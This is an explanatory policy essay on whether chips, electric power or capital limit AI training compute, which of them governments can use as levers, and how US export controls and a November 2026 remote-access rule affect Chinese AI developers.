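# Which Input Limits AI Scaling, and What That Means for AI Governance

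## Binding inputs, slack inputs and what counts as a lever

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers set those numbers by training the model. Computers run it on a vast number of examples, measure the error in its output, and adjust each number slightly to reduce that error. Researchers count this arithmetic in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. The total for a training run is its training compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimated in 2024 that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

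Companies keep increasing training compute because doing so has reliably produced better models. In the data behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the compute used for the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) attributes this growth to scaling laws, the observed regularity that a model's error falls smoothly as its size, data and training compute increase. Data, algorithms and the people who produce them matter too, but Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, commissioned by Google DeepMind, treats compute as the input that determines the pace of progress. It argues that the most useful algorithms are those that make use of more compute, and that compute can itself generate training data. It concedes that compute's role is uncertain, and that capabilities could improve faster than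 it predicts if compute turns out not to be the bottleneck.

Running a trained model to answer users, known as inference, also takes compute. Epoch's analysts estimate that inference uses 60 to 80% of large developers' compute.

Getting compute takes chips, electric power and capital. Epoch AI worked out the main quantities for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained in 72 days on 16,000 H100s. The H100 is an Nvidia data-center chip that performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at the precision Meta used. At full speed, those chips would have done about 10²⁶ FLOP in that time. The run used 4 × 10²⁵, or 40% of that, since chips in a large cluster never work at their theoretical maximum all the time. Epoch put the power capacity behind the run at 27 megawatts (MW), about what 23,000 US households consume on average. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, put the cost of servers for a cluster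 of 100,000 H100s at more than $4 billion.

Because chips differ in speed, analysts often count them in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power. The largest site held about 100,000 H100-equivalents in mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), and Epoch expected the largest site to reach 1.4 million in 2026.

### A site with one gigawatt

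The binding input is the one whose shortage currently limits how much AI compute developers can use, so a little more of it yields more compute. An input is slack if developers have more of it than the binding input lets them use, so a small cut to it changes little. Compute can keep growing even when an input is binding. For example, power could be the binding input in a country that doubles its data-center power every year, and compute would then grow about as fast as power, plus any gains from better chips.

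The number of chips a data center can run is limited by how many it has or how many it can power, whichever is smaller. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts the demand of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts (MW), or 1.3 kilowatts (kW) per chip. This follows from Nvidia's data sheet, which gives 10.2 kW for a server with eight H100s. At that rate, a site with one gigawatt (GW, or 1,000 MW) can power about 769,000 H100s. An owner with 500,000 H100s on such a site is therefore limited by chips, while an owner with a million is limited by power.

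| | 500,000 chips on site | 1,000,000 chips on site |
|---|---|---|
| Power needed to run them all | 650 MW | 1,300 MW |
| Chips running at 1 GW | 500,000 | 769,000 |
| Chips running after a 20% cut in power | 500,000 | 615,000 |
| Chips running after a 20% loss of chips | 400,000 | 769,000 |

The owner of 500,000 chips is chip-bound. Losing a fifth of its chips would cut its compute by a fifth, but losing a fifth of its power would have no effect. The owner of a million chips is power-bound, so losing a fifth of its power would cut its compute by a fifth, but it could lose 200,000 chips without any drop in compute.

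However, an input is slack only until a cut exceeds the spare amount. The chip-bound owner can lose 35% of the site's power before any chip has to shut down, but every megawatt lost after that shuts down more chips. Cutting off all power stops both sites. Anyone who wants to use a slack input against a developer therefore has to know how much of it is spare.

Whether power is slack is harder to know than the arithmetic suggests, because published figures for power per chip differ. The estimate in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) works out to about 1 kW per H100-equivalent. SemiAnalysis gave more than 150 MW for 100,000 chips, and Epoch AI in 2024 used a peak of 1.7 kW per H100, including cooling and losses in power distribution. Much of the difference comes from what each figure includes. For Nvidia's newer GB200 systems, Epoch AI estimated that a whole site at peak draws 2.44 times as much power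 as its AI chips alone, including the rest of each server, the networking between servers, and cooling. At 1.7 kW per chip, 500,000 H100s need 850 MW. If their owner's power is cut by 20%, from 1,000 MW to 800 MW, about 471,000 chips can keep running, which is a 6% loss of compute.

Power per chip also varies across generations. The Next Web (2026) reported a letter of intent between Microsoft and the data-center company Nscale for 1.35 GW and about 430,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, or about 3 kW per chip. It is therefore hard to tell which input binds from a chip count without knowing the type of chip.

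### Where capital comes in

The example leaves out money, which differs from the other inputs because it buys both of them. The owner of the site with spare power may have stopped at 500,000 chips because the manufacturer had no more to sell, because an export rule barred the sale, or because no lender would finance another order. The site looks the same from outside in all three cases, so the test is whether more money would bring more chips. If it would, capital is the binding input, and the lender has influence that a chip exporter lacks.

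Statements that power or chips "are the bottleneck" also make sense only with a date and a planning horizon. Epoch AI judged in 2024 that a developer willing to pay for new power stations could get far more electricity if it planned three to five years ahead. It expected the infrastructure to power the chips to cost around 40% as much as the chips by 2030. A site that is short of power this year may therefore be short because its developer lacked capital or foresight four years ago.

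Inputs can also substitute for one another, within limits. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) compares chips at a fixed 150 MW, which can run 108,000 H100s or 86,000 newer GB200s held to 960 watts each. The GB200 cluster delivers 1.9 times the throughput of the H100 cluster. At a higher power limit per chip, only 74,000 GB200s fit, and although each does slightly more work, the cluster delivers only 1.7 times the H100 throughput. An owner short of power would therefore choose the lower limit, while an owner short of chips might prefer the higher one. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* shows a similar substitution at a real site, with an estimated 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW of power for computing equipment, at a capital cost of $9.0 billion. Epoch projects that this will grow to 904,000 on 395 MW, at $15.0 billion, by the third quarter of 2028. Developers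 can also train over more months or across several sites with separate power supplies, and Epoch AI notes that Google DeepMind has already trained models across more than one campus. A lever on a slack input is therefore weak but not useless. For instance, withholding the most efficient chips from a power-bound developer removes the easiest way around its power shortage, even though it has chips to spare.

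The binding input has changed over time, or at least expert opinion about it has. Pilz and Heim, in *Compute at Scale* (2023), expected hardware to be the most severe bottleneck if AI grew very fast. A year later Epoch AI thought power was likely to bind first in the years to 2030, followed by chip manufacturing, though it noted that chip packaging and memory were constraining expansion at the time. By late 2025 *A Unified Metric Architecture for AI Infrastructure* (2025) described the constraint as shifting rapidly from chips to power, and added that removing one bottleneck generally exposes another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, however, considers neither power nor chip supply likely to stop the largest training runs from growing before 2030, if investment holds up. These forecasts are for the world or the United States, and the binding input can differ between countries at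 the same time, as it appears to between the United States and China.

### Levers

A lever is a point at which some actor can change the pace or conduct of AI development by granting, withholding or attaching conditions to an input. Whether an input offers one depends on four questions:

1. Is the input scarce, so that developers would feel its loss?
2. Does an identifiable actor control it?
3. Can that actor single out frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models and the firms that build them, from everyone else who uses the input?
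4. Does the actor want to?

Some inputs to a chip can be scarcer than others. In an AI processor, advanced packaging joins logic dies, which do the calculating, to high-bandwidth memory. According to figures cited in *Measured from the feed* (2026), the four largest AI chip designers took about 90% of the world's advanced packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic production. A government that rationed packaging would have hit AI almost at once. Rationing advanced logic would probably have hurt other buyers first, since the AI designers needed only a small share and could outbid most of them.

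Limits on electricity are hard to target at AI alone. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW, and *How to Catch a GPU* quotes an estimate, probably an undercount, that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide exceed that level. Most of them do ordinary computing. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80% of data-center power went to uses other than AI. A utility that cut back every customer of this size would mainly hurt banks and web hosts. Targeting gets easier at larger scales, because hardly anything else draws a gigawatt at one location. Epoch AI mentions aluminum smelters as the nearest comparison.

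The motives of whoever controls an input get less attention than they deserve. In August 2026 StorageReview reported that Nvidia had agreed to back OpenAI's lease on a large data-center campus in Pike County, Ohio, until the lease reaches 20 years, OpenAI ends it or OpenAI earns a good credit rating, among other conditions. Nvidia therefore has influence over OpenAI through both chips and money, and strong commercial reasons to use it to speed OpenAI up. A utility that earns its return on new connections has a similar incentive. Often the practical question is which government can compel the company that controls the input. Export controls work this way, by forbidding sales that Nvidia would like to make.

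### What makes an input governable

The best-known treatment of these matters comes from Sastry and colleagues, who argue that four properties make computing hardware a good target for policy.

The first property is detectability. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips in large buildings with heavy power and cooling, which outsiders can find. Epoch AI uses satellite images and permits to track 99 AI data centers with 15.7 GW of computing power demand. But Sastry and colleagues write that an owner could hide a site underground or inside another industrial facility, and that locating a data center does not reveal which models run in it.

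An input is excludable if someone can keep others from using it. Two developers cannot use the same chip's capacity at the same time, and whoever holds the chip can disconnect an unwanted user. Data and algorithms are harder to restrict because anyone with a copy can make another. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. But the power to exclude belongs to whoever holds the chips. An exporting country has it only until the chips leave, and afterwards has to rely on the buyer, on inspectors or on the threat of withholding the next shipment.

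Chips are also quantifiable. Officials can count them, look up their speed, memory and connection bandwidth in published specifications, and write a rule that applies above a certain number. Talent, by contrast, has no good unit of measurement, and civil liberties rightly limit how far a state may control it.

Finally, the supply chain for AI chips is concentrated. Sastry and colleagues point out that TSMC in Taiwan makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and that it depends on one Dutch company, ASML, for the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon. They add that Nvidia held over 90% of the market for data-center GPUs, the type of chip most used for AI. New suppliers take years to appear, though Sastry and colleagues allow that the concentration could change.

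They rated compute "high" on all four properties and data, algorithms and talent "medium" or "low" on every one. They did not rate electric power or capital. The table's chip column follows their assessment, including its caveats. The other two columns extend their definitions, so a reader could reasonably move some entries up or down a step. The last row adds a property they did not use in that comparison.

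| | AI chips | Electric power | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High for large clusters, low for a few thousand chips | High at hundreds of megawatts, low near 10 MW | Medium: listed companies publish their spending, private lenders much less |
| Excludable | High before sale; afterwards mainly by whoever holds the chips | Medium: a utility can refuse a connection, but an owner can generate on site | Low to medium: a developer can turn to another lender or to its own profits |
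| Quantifiable | High: number of chips times published speed | High in megawatts; compute per megawatt varies with the chip | High in dollars; a poor guide to compute |
| Concentrated supply | High worldwide | Low worldwide, high locally, where one utility may serve the whole area | Low to medium: many possible sources, few able to lend tens of billions |
| Can be stockpiled | Yes, though chips lose value as better ones appear | Hardly; owners can build plants and connections ahead of need | Yes, as cash or committed credit |

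A lever acts more slowly when developers can stockpile the input it restricts. Chips keep working after sales stop, so an embargo slows a developer's growth without reducing its existing stock, and a developer who expects an embargo can buy early. Stockpiled chips do fall behind newer ones; Scher and Thiergart cite an improvement of about 30% a year in computing per dollar. Developers use electricity as it arrives, so losing the supply idles chips the same day. Withholding capital acts more slowly than an embargo or a power cut because it mostly affects sites that nobody has built yet.

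The four properties have no bearing on whether an input is scarce or whether its controller wishes to use it. Even if power is what limits AI scaling, it does not follow that governments should regulate AI through its power supply. Sastry and colleagues draw a similar distinction, arguing separately that compute matters for frontier models and that governing it is feasible.

In 2024, Epoch AI expected power to limit AI scaling before chips did. A few months later, Scher and Thiergart, writing about how states could verify an agreement to limit AI, recommended that inspectors concentrate on tracking chips. They argued that developers can split a training run across sites of 5,000 H100s each. Such a site draws about 6 MW, as much as some 5,500 US homes, and a determined state could hide it. Fewer than 20 factories make the chips, and the chips are closer to the activity that the agreement would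 restrict. Both groups can be right, because Epoch AI was forecasting growth, while Scher and Thiergart were asking what inspectors can monitor most reliably.

How much scarcity matters depends on the governing actor's goal. Slowing developers down requires restricting an input they would miss. Imposing conditions also requires such an input, because developers won't accept terms for something they already have in surplus. Scarcity isn't needed for monitoring, since a chip registry gives inspectors the same information either way. A cap on chip sales, however, slows a developer limited by power mainly by denying it more efficient chips.

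## When chips are the limit: export controls and rules on computing power

If chips are the input that limits most developers, governments along the chip supply chain can do more to slow or steer AI than governments that control only electricity or money. How much each can do depends on which part of a chip its companies make.

### Who makes AI chips

Four kinds of company contribute to an AI chip: makers of lithography machines, foundries (factories that make chips to other companies' designs), makers of high-bandwidth memory, and packaging plants. Each has very few leading companies. Only ASML in the Netherlands makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that foundries use for the most advanced dies. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the logic dies and does much of the advanced packaging. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all high-bandwidth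 memory.

A finished chip needs every part, so the scarcest part sets total output. Suppose suppliers could provide logic dies for 10 million chips a year, packaging for 8 million and memory for 6 million. The industry would make 6 million chips. If South Korea then withheld enough memory for 2 million, output would fall to 4 million, and chip designers worldwide would compete for the remaining memory. Losing a fifth of the logic dies would not reduce output, because the remaining 8 million would still be more than the memory supply could match.

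The United States has few of these factories, so its influence comes from the American companies that design the chips and the American machines and software that foreign factories use. Under its foreign direct product rules, the US government claims authority over goods that foreign factories make with this technology. A foreign-made AI chip that falls under US export rules stays under them after a manufacturer builds it into a foreign-made server (National Law Review, 2026). A server maker in Taiwan therefore needs an American license to ship Nvidia's best chips to China.

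Export controls depend on allies, particularly for the machines that make chips. A bill before Congress, the MATCH Act, would press the Netherlands and Japan to further restrict sales of these machines to China, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*. If either government declined, China could expand its own chip production faster, even without access to Nvidia's best chips.

### US controls from 2022 to 2026

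In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips, the computers that contain them and the machines that make them. Nvidia responded by making versions for China with slower connections between chips, to stay under the limits. BIS closed this loophole a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains that BIS stopped testing for connection speed and instead tested for performance density, which is computing power relative to the chip's area. BIS also extended license requirements to 43 countries to stop buyers from routing chips through those countries.

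The next rules covered earlier stages of the supply chain. In December 2024 BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory and more chip-making machines in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). A month later it gave foundries and packaging firms new procedures for checking whose chips they handle, in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Without such checks, a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's chips could design its own and order them from a foreign foundry. In January 2025 BIS also issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, but the Trump administration never enforced it.

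The government has also loosened controls when it had other goals. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, and that summer it allowed them again. K&L Gates' *White House Announces One-Year Suspension Of BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025) describes how the government, as part of trade talks with China, suspended until November 2026 a rule that extended export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, which has the same computing power as the H100 but more memory.

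BIS put the H200 decision into effect in January 2026 with *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), under which it reviews license applications case by case instead of presuming denial. The rule limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what the seller ships to customers for use in the United States. Sellers may not divert foundry capacity from American customers, and buyers must screen out unauthorized remote users. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that the chips also had to pass independent testing in the United States and that a 25% tariff applied when they entered the country on their way to China.

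Far fewer chips arrived than BIS approved. Licensing records that the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee published on 19 November 2026, in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), show that companies asked to send 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS approved more than 879,000. The approvals cover AMD's MI325X as well as the H200, and The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) lists 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. The table compares these approvals with deliveries reported in Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026), Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026), James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026), and CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong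 Kong as China withholds import approval*.

| Date | Approvals and deliveries | Source |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 to May 2026 | BIS approves 879,000 chips of 3.4 million requested | House Foreign Affairs Committee |
| May 2026 | About 10 Chinese companies have clearance; none has received an H200 | Outlook India |
| July 2026 | A US official tells Congress that "very few" H200s have reached mainland China or Hong Kong | Quaggin |
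| August 2026 | China licenses the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent | James |
| Early November 2026 | Several large firms have about 10,000 H200s each; about 600,000 wait in Hong Kong | CNA |
| 17 November 2026 | Nvidia says it no longer ships licensed chips of this generation to China | Financial Express |

Even if ten firms had received 10,000 chips each, that would be 100,000, about 11% of the approvals. The Hong Kong stockpile is the least certain figure because it comes from two unnamed people, and it is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed chips of this generation to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October. That would be $4,000 each for 600,000 chips, about a tenth of what one cost in a server on China's unofficial market a year earlier. Either the stockpile is smaller than reported or Nvidia recorded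 many of the sales at another time.

Beijing caused much of the gap. According to a Reuters story carried by CNA, the Chinese government withheld approval for large imports because it did not want to rely more on American technology. Officials reportedly wanted companies to use Chinese chips first for inference and keep the H200s for training. The US and Chinese governments therefore both contributed to the shortage inside China in late 2026, and a US decision to sell more chips would have eased it only if Beijing had let them in.

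### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Chinese companies could also rent computing power abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips after the United States restricted sales to China. Data centers there bought the chips and sold Chinese customers time on them.

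BIS acted against this practice with an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (RIN 0694-AK50), which took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS stated in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. The political trigger was a scandal over Nvidia's links to a customer that officials suspected of diverting chips to China. The scandal had led Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to resign days before, though Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November. Lawyers described the rule as long-awaited, so the scandal probably explains its timing better than its content.

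Exporters of advanced AI chips, or of servers that contain them, need a license if they know that the chips will go to a data center that gives covered companies more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". Being aware that this is highly probable counts as knowing. Covered companies are those headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The requirement also applies when a data center changes what it does with chips it already has. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), an operator in Malaysia that bought chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company above the threshold needs its own license, even if it had no part in importing them.

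Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 15,832. Aggregate TPP is the sum across all the chips, so the threshold of 12 million equals about 758 H100s. National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, or five racks of 72, also exceed it. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a customer could have received more than twice the threshold each year without a license.

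A cluster of 758 H100s is small for frontier training. Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 405B would have taken more than four years on it. The cluster would draw about one megawatt, so an inspector could not identify it by its power use. BIS therefore has to rely on sales records and on what data centers disclose about their customers.

**Linked data centers.** The threshold applies to one data center or to several that share resources and work as one. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that digital links count as well as physical ones. Scher and Thiergart worried that developers would split a training run across smaller sites, which this definition would count together. Unconnected sites count separately, so the rule affects large training runs more than scattered small jobs.

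**Customer checks.** A chip seller must collect evidence of how the data center screens its customers, including whether anyone in a covered country owns or controls them. If the data center refuses or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the checks also cover customers from other countries who train models for Chinese companies or supply models to them. The license requirement does not apply to computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that rank products for online shoppers, but the exporter must report the arrangement.

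Data centers that already served covered companies above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, or until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license if they want to continue. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". BIS can no longer withhold the chips these operators already have, so it is trying to influence how they use them by threatening to restrict future shipments. The threat works on operators who need more chips, so it is strongest when chips are the limiting input.

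Exporters now need a license to send advanced AI chips to five more countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil), whatever the chips are for. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher in these countries than elsewhere. It reviews applications case by case and considers how well each country enforces its own export controls. A recipient with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States is exempt if the exporter reports the product, quantity and parties to BIS each month. Holland & Knight lists a separate license requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies.

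Foundries and packaging firms also face tighter rules. They must treat certain advanced logic chips as restricted data-center chips unless they can show otherwise, and BIS removed some of the ways they could do so. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for chip designers in countries such as Israel, whose companies cannot qualify for one of the two kinds of approved status.

The rule does not cover data centers inside the United States, because renting out chips that have never left the country involves no export. Chinese companies are already looking into renting capacity in the United States and Europe through local entities without obvious ties to China, according to a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times. The people who described these plans called them risky and said clusters big enough for training would be hard to find.

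### The dispute over legal authority

BIS had long held that selling computing power is not an export, because a cloud provider sends its customer no goods, software or technology. The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to a 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it authority over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale argues that BIS seems to have thought it needed a new law, and says it is unclear whether existing law supports every part of the interim final rule.

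BIS calls the rule a logical extension of existing controls, which have long depended on what a buyer will do with an item. On this view, BIS still regulates goods and has only added a forbidden use to the conditions for exporting a chip. This defense looks convincing for a new sale, where a chip crosses a border and the seller knows its destination. It is weaker for chips that a foreign company already owns and has not moved. BIS reaches those chips by treating a change in who rents them as a transfer within the country.

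BIS also claims that some of these rentals were illegal all along. Its October 2023 rule required a license for chips exported "for an entity" with headquarters in China. BIS now reads this phrase to cover any case in which a Chinese company remotely used more than half of a data center's compute, and it advises companies in violation to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier deployments contestable. The bureau's own guidance of May 2025 makes them harder to defend. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025), BIS told suppliers that training AI models for Chinese companies was a warning sign of possible military uses, which would have been an odd way to describe something that already required a license in many cases.

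Whatever a court might decide, the dispute matters less for companies that want to keep buying from Nvidia, because few data center operators would risk their chip supply to test the legal authority. That authority would matter more if chips became plentiful, or if operators could buy good ones from a supplier outside American jurisdiction.

### Early effects in China

China has ample electricity and engineers, so losing chips reduces its computing power fairly directly. Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, told The Straits Times that overseas data centers supply roughly 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese firms. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, projected before the rule that this overseas supply would grow from about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later.

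These figures suggest that Chinese firms would have about 30% less compute if they lost all their rented capacity and could not replace it. That is about six months of growth for a firm that doubles its compute every year. The larger loss would be the 1.8 million H100-equivalents they had been expected to add in 2027. Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, planned to make around 750,000 of its latest chip in 2026. Even if each equaled an H100, a year's output would replace less than half of that growth. Actual losses will depend on how many licenses BIS grants and how many operators comply.

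China's largest technology companies warned investors within days. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said on an earnings call on 18 November that less access to advanced computing could mean a future generation of its Hunyuan model takes longer to develop. "It sets everyone back in China," he said. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said a day later that the company could scale back its long-term target for data center expansion. An analyst at Maybank said that at least two of Nvidia's server partners had suspended deliveries to customers in Southeast Asia, and lenders paused at least one loan for chips there.

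This evidence reflects what companies expect, and they have reasons to prepare investors for bad news. It will take months to see whether Chinese models actually arrive later. The shortage also predates the rule. Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, suspended new subscriptions in July after releasing a popular model, and apologized in October for limiting usage. DeepSeek began restricting its chatbot in mid-November to prioritize training. Prices also suggest an earlier shortage. CNA reported that by the end of October a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, three times its price a year earlier.

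### Do controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

The main objection to chip controls is that they push China to build its own supply. Huang has argued that the United States is better off if China relies on American technology than if it develops chips outside American control. Export controls would no longer affect a country with a full domestic supply chain, so using them now might make them ineffective later. The new rule seems to have strengthened Chinese companies' resolve. The Straits Times describes domestic chips as moving from a back-up plan to a priority, and a scholar who advises Beijing told the paper that the restrictions gave China a window to develop. DeepSeek has been training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei's chips. If it succeeds, other Chinese developers will have less reason to doubt that domestic hardware can train frontier models.

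One reply is that Beijing had already chosen self-sufficiency. Mike Kuiken, vice chair of the congressional US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, says Chinese leaders intend to steal the technology, build it, or both. Beijing's decision to hold back imports of the H200, which Chinese companies badly wanted and Washington had agreed to sell, supports his view. Defenders of Huang's position can answer that the controls, which began in 2022, made Beijing cautious. That may be true, but then most of the damage is done, and renewed sales would not easily undo it. A Chinese company that buys H200s in 2026 will not come to depend on Nvidia if its government requires it to switch to Huawei as soon as it can.

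A shortage of machines, not customers, limited Chinese chip production in late 2026. SMIC, China's leading foundry, was running at 98% of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek faced waits of more than a year for the latest chips. If Chinese chipmakers lacked customers, export controls would help Huawei by giving it Nvidia's share of the Chinese market, which Wang puts at 55% in 2025. But more orders cannot raise output much when factories are already full, and controls on chip-making equipment limit how quickly China can add new ones. The Wall Street Journal report put China at least 10 years behind the United States in making the best chips, although such estimates are rough.

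The self-sufficiency objection is stronger over a longer period. Money and attention from Chinese technology companies could help domestic toolmakers improve, and nobody knows how fast. Rui Ma, founder of the research firm Tech Buzz China, thinks tighter controls could bring self-sufficiency forward but that it "is going to take a while". The case for the controls therefore depends on the next several years of AI development being unusually important. Someone who expects AI to matter most after 2035 should give the objection much more weight. The objection is also stronger against limits on finished chips than against limits on chip-making machines, because only limits on chips create new demand for Chinese producers without also slowing their expansion.

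### Diversion and weaker chips

Another objection is that chips reach China anyway. They can pass through resellers and third countries. The Wall Street Journal report says China has built several large clusters with smuggled hardware, including Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips, and the House committee says Nvidia's license applications named possible smuggling fronts as intermediaries. But people in the industry told the newspaper that the smuggled chips fall far short of what Chinese developers need for training. High prices on the unofficial market suggest the same, because a plentiful supply would have pushed them down.

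Leakage weakens a control roughly in proportion to the share of blocked chips that still arrive. If a tenth get through, the rule achieves about nine tenths of its intended cut, and buyers pay more for the chips they get. No public source gives a reliable total for diverted chips, so the actual share is unknown. The monthly reports for the five new countries may help, because BIS will be able to compare the number of chips entering each country with the number that data centers there claim to operate. But the reports cover only sales to American-owned recipients, so BIS will have to learn about other recipients through its licenses.

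Legal sales of weaker chips may matter as much. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the export rules, at a combined list price of more than $35 billion. Limits on each chip's performance do not limit how many chips a company buys. Weaker chips need more power and networking to do the same work, but this is less of a problem for a buyer with plenty of electricity.

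## Export controls when America is short of power and China is short of chips

A common account of the United States and China is that American AI developers lack electricity while Chinese developers lack chips. The account has two premises:

1. American developers can get more chips than they can power.
2. Chinese developers can power more chips than they can get.

If America is short of power and China is short of chips, an extra chip adds more computing power in China than in the United States. Export controls would then greatly limit Chinese computing power but do little for American buyers, who would lack the electricity to run more chips. The evidence that China is short of chips is much stronger than the evidence that America is short of power.

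### Is America short of power?

*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a 2025 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, calls electricity the "most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity. Most of its evidence concerns developers, who care more about how soon a site can get electricity than about the price of power, the land or even the supply of chips. Data centers in Northern Virginia, the world's largest market for them, faced waits of up to seven years for power. According to CSIS, the largest cloud companies could not get enough electricity for the chips they already owned.

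CSIS traces the US power shortage to power plants. The rated capacity of American plants grew by 172 GW after 2010, to 1,318 GW. But a grid has to meet demand in its worst hours, when solar panels may produce little. PJM, the largest US grid operator, therefore counts a solar plant at 13% of its rated capacity, a wind farm at 34% and a coal plant at 84%. By this measure, American capacity has stagnated since 2010 because wind and solar replaced coal.

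Analysts at SemiAnalysis have a similar view of the grid. In *US Grid Constraints*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) expect the country to add barely 15 GW of dependable capacity a year, while new data centers add 21 GW of demand in 2026 and 84 GW in 2030. They expect spare capacity to run out by 2027. But they don't expect this to stop data centers from opening, and they think well over half of new American ones will generate their own electricity from 2028. They also report that developers got around the shortage of large gas turbines more easily than many had feared.

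Developers can afford to build their own power plants. SemiAnalysis estimates that an off-grid plant for a 1 GW data center costs about $5 billion. OpenAI has committed more than $150 billion to Oracle for two campuses with their own power plants and 2.7 GW of computing capacity, or about $55 billion per gigawatt. A company spending that much on a campus won't delay it for years to save $5 billion on a power plant.

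Epoch AI's analysts have become less worried about power. In 2024 they expected it to limit AI scaling before chips did, and they still saw it as the most likely obstacle after a later study, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. But in December 2025, Anson Ho and three colleagues wrote in "Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?", part of Epoch AI's *AI energy use* collection, that power is "less of a bottleneck than you think".

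In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) gives Epoch's reasons for thinking that American power supply will "probably" keep up, even if AI data centers need 100 GW by 2030, close to the 120 GW that all of American industry averaged in 2025. Electricity is cheap compared with chips, so operators who can pay for chips can probably pay for power. Operators could also free up 76 GW of grid capacity by partly shutting down at peak hours. This would cut their annual consumption by 0.25%, the equivalent of switching off for about 22 hours a year. Ostrovsky concedes that data centers would already do this if it were easy.

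CSIS and Ostrovsky both cite xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which ran its first Memphis data center on gas generators because the wait for grid power was too long. CSIS uses the example to show how scarce electricity is, since the generators cost far more to run than a large power plant. Ostrovsky points out that xAI still opened the 140 MW site in 122 days, which shows how quickly a developer can get around the scarcity. Both are right, but only Ostrovsky's point helps answer whether power limits the amount of computing. If developers can overcome a shortage within months by paying more, it raises their costs but does little to limit their growth.

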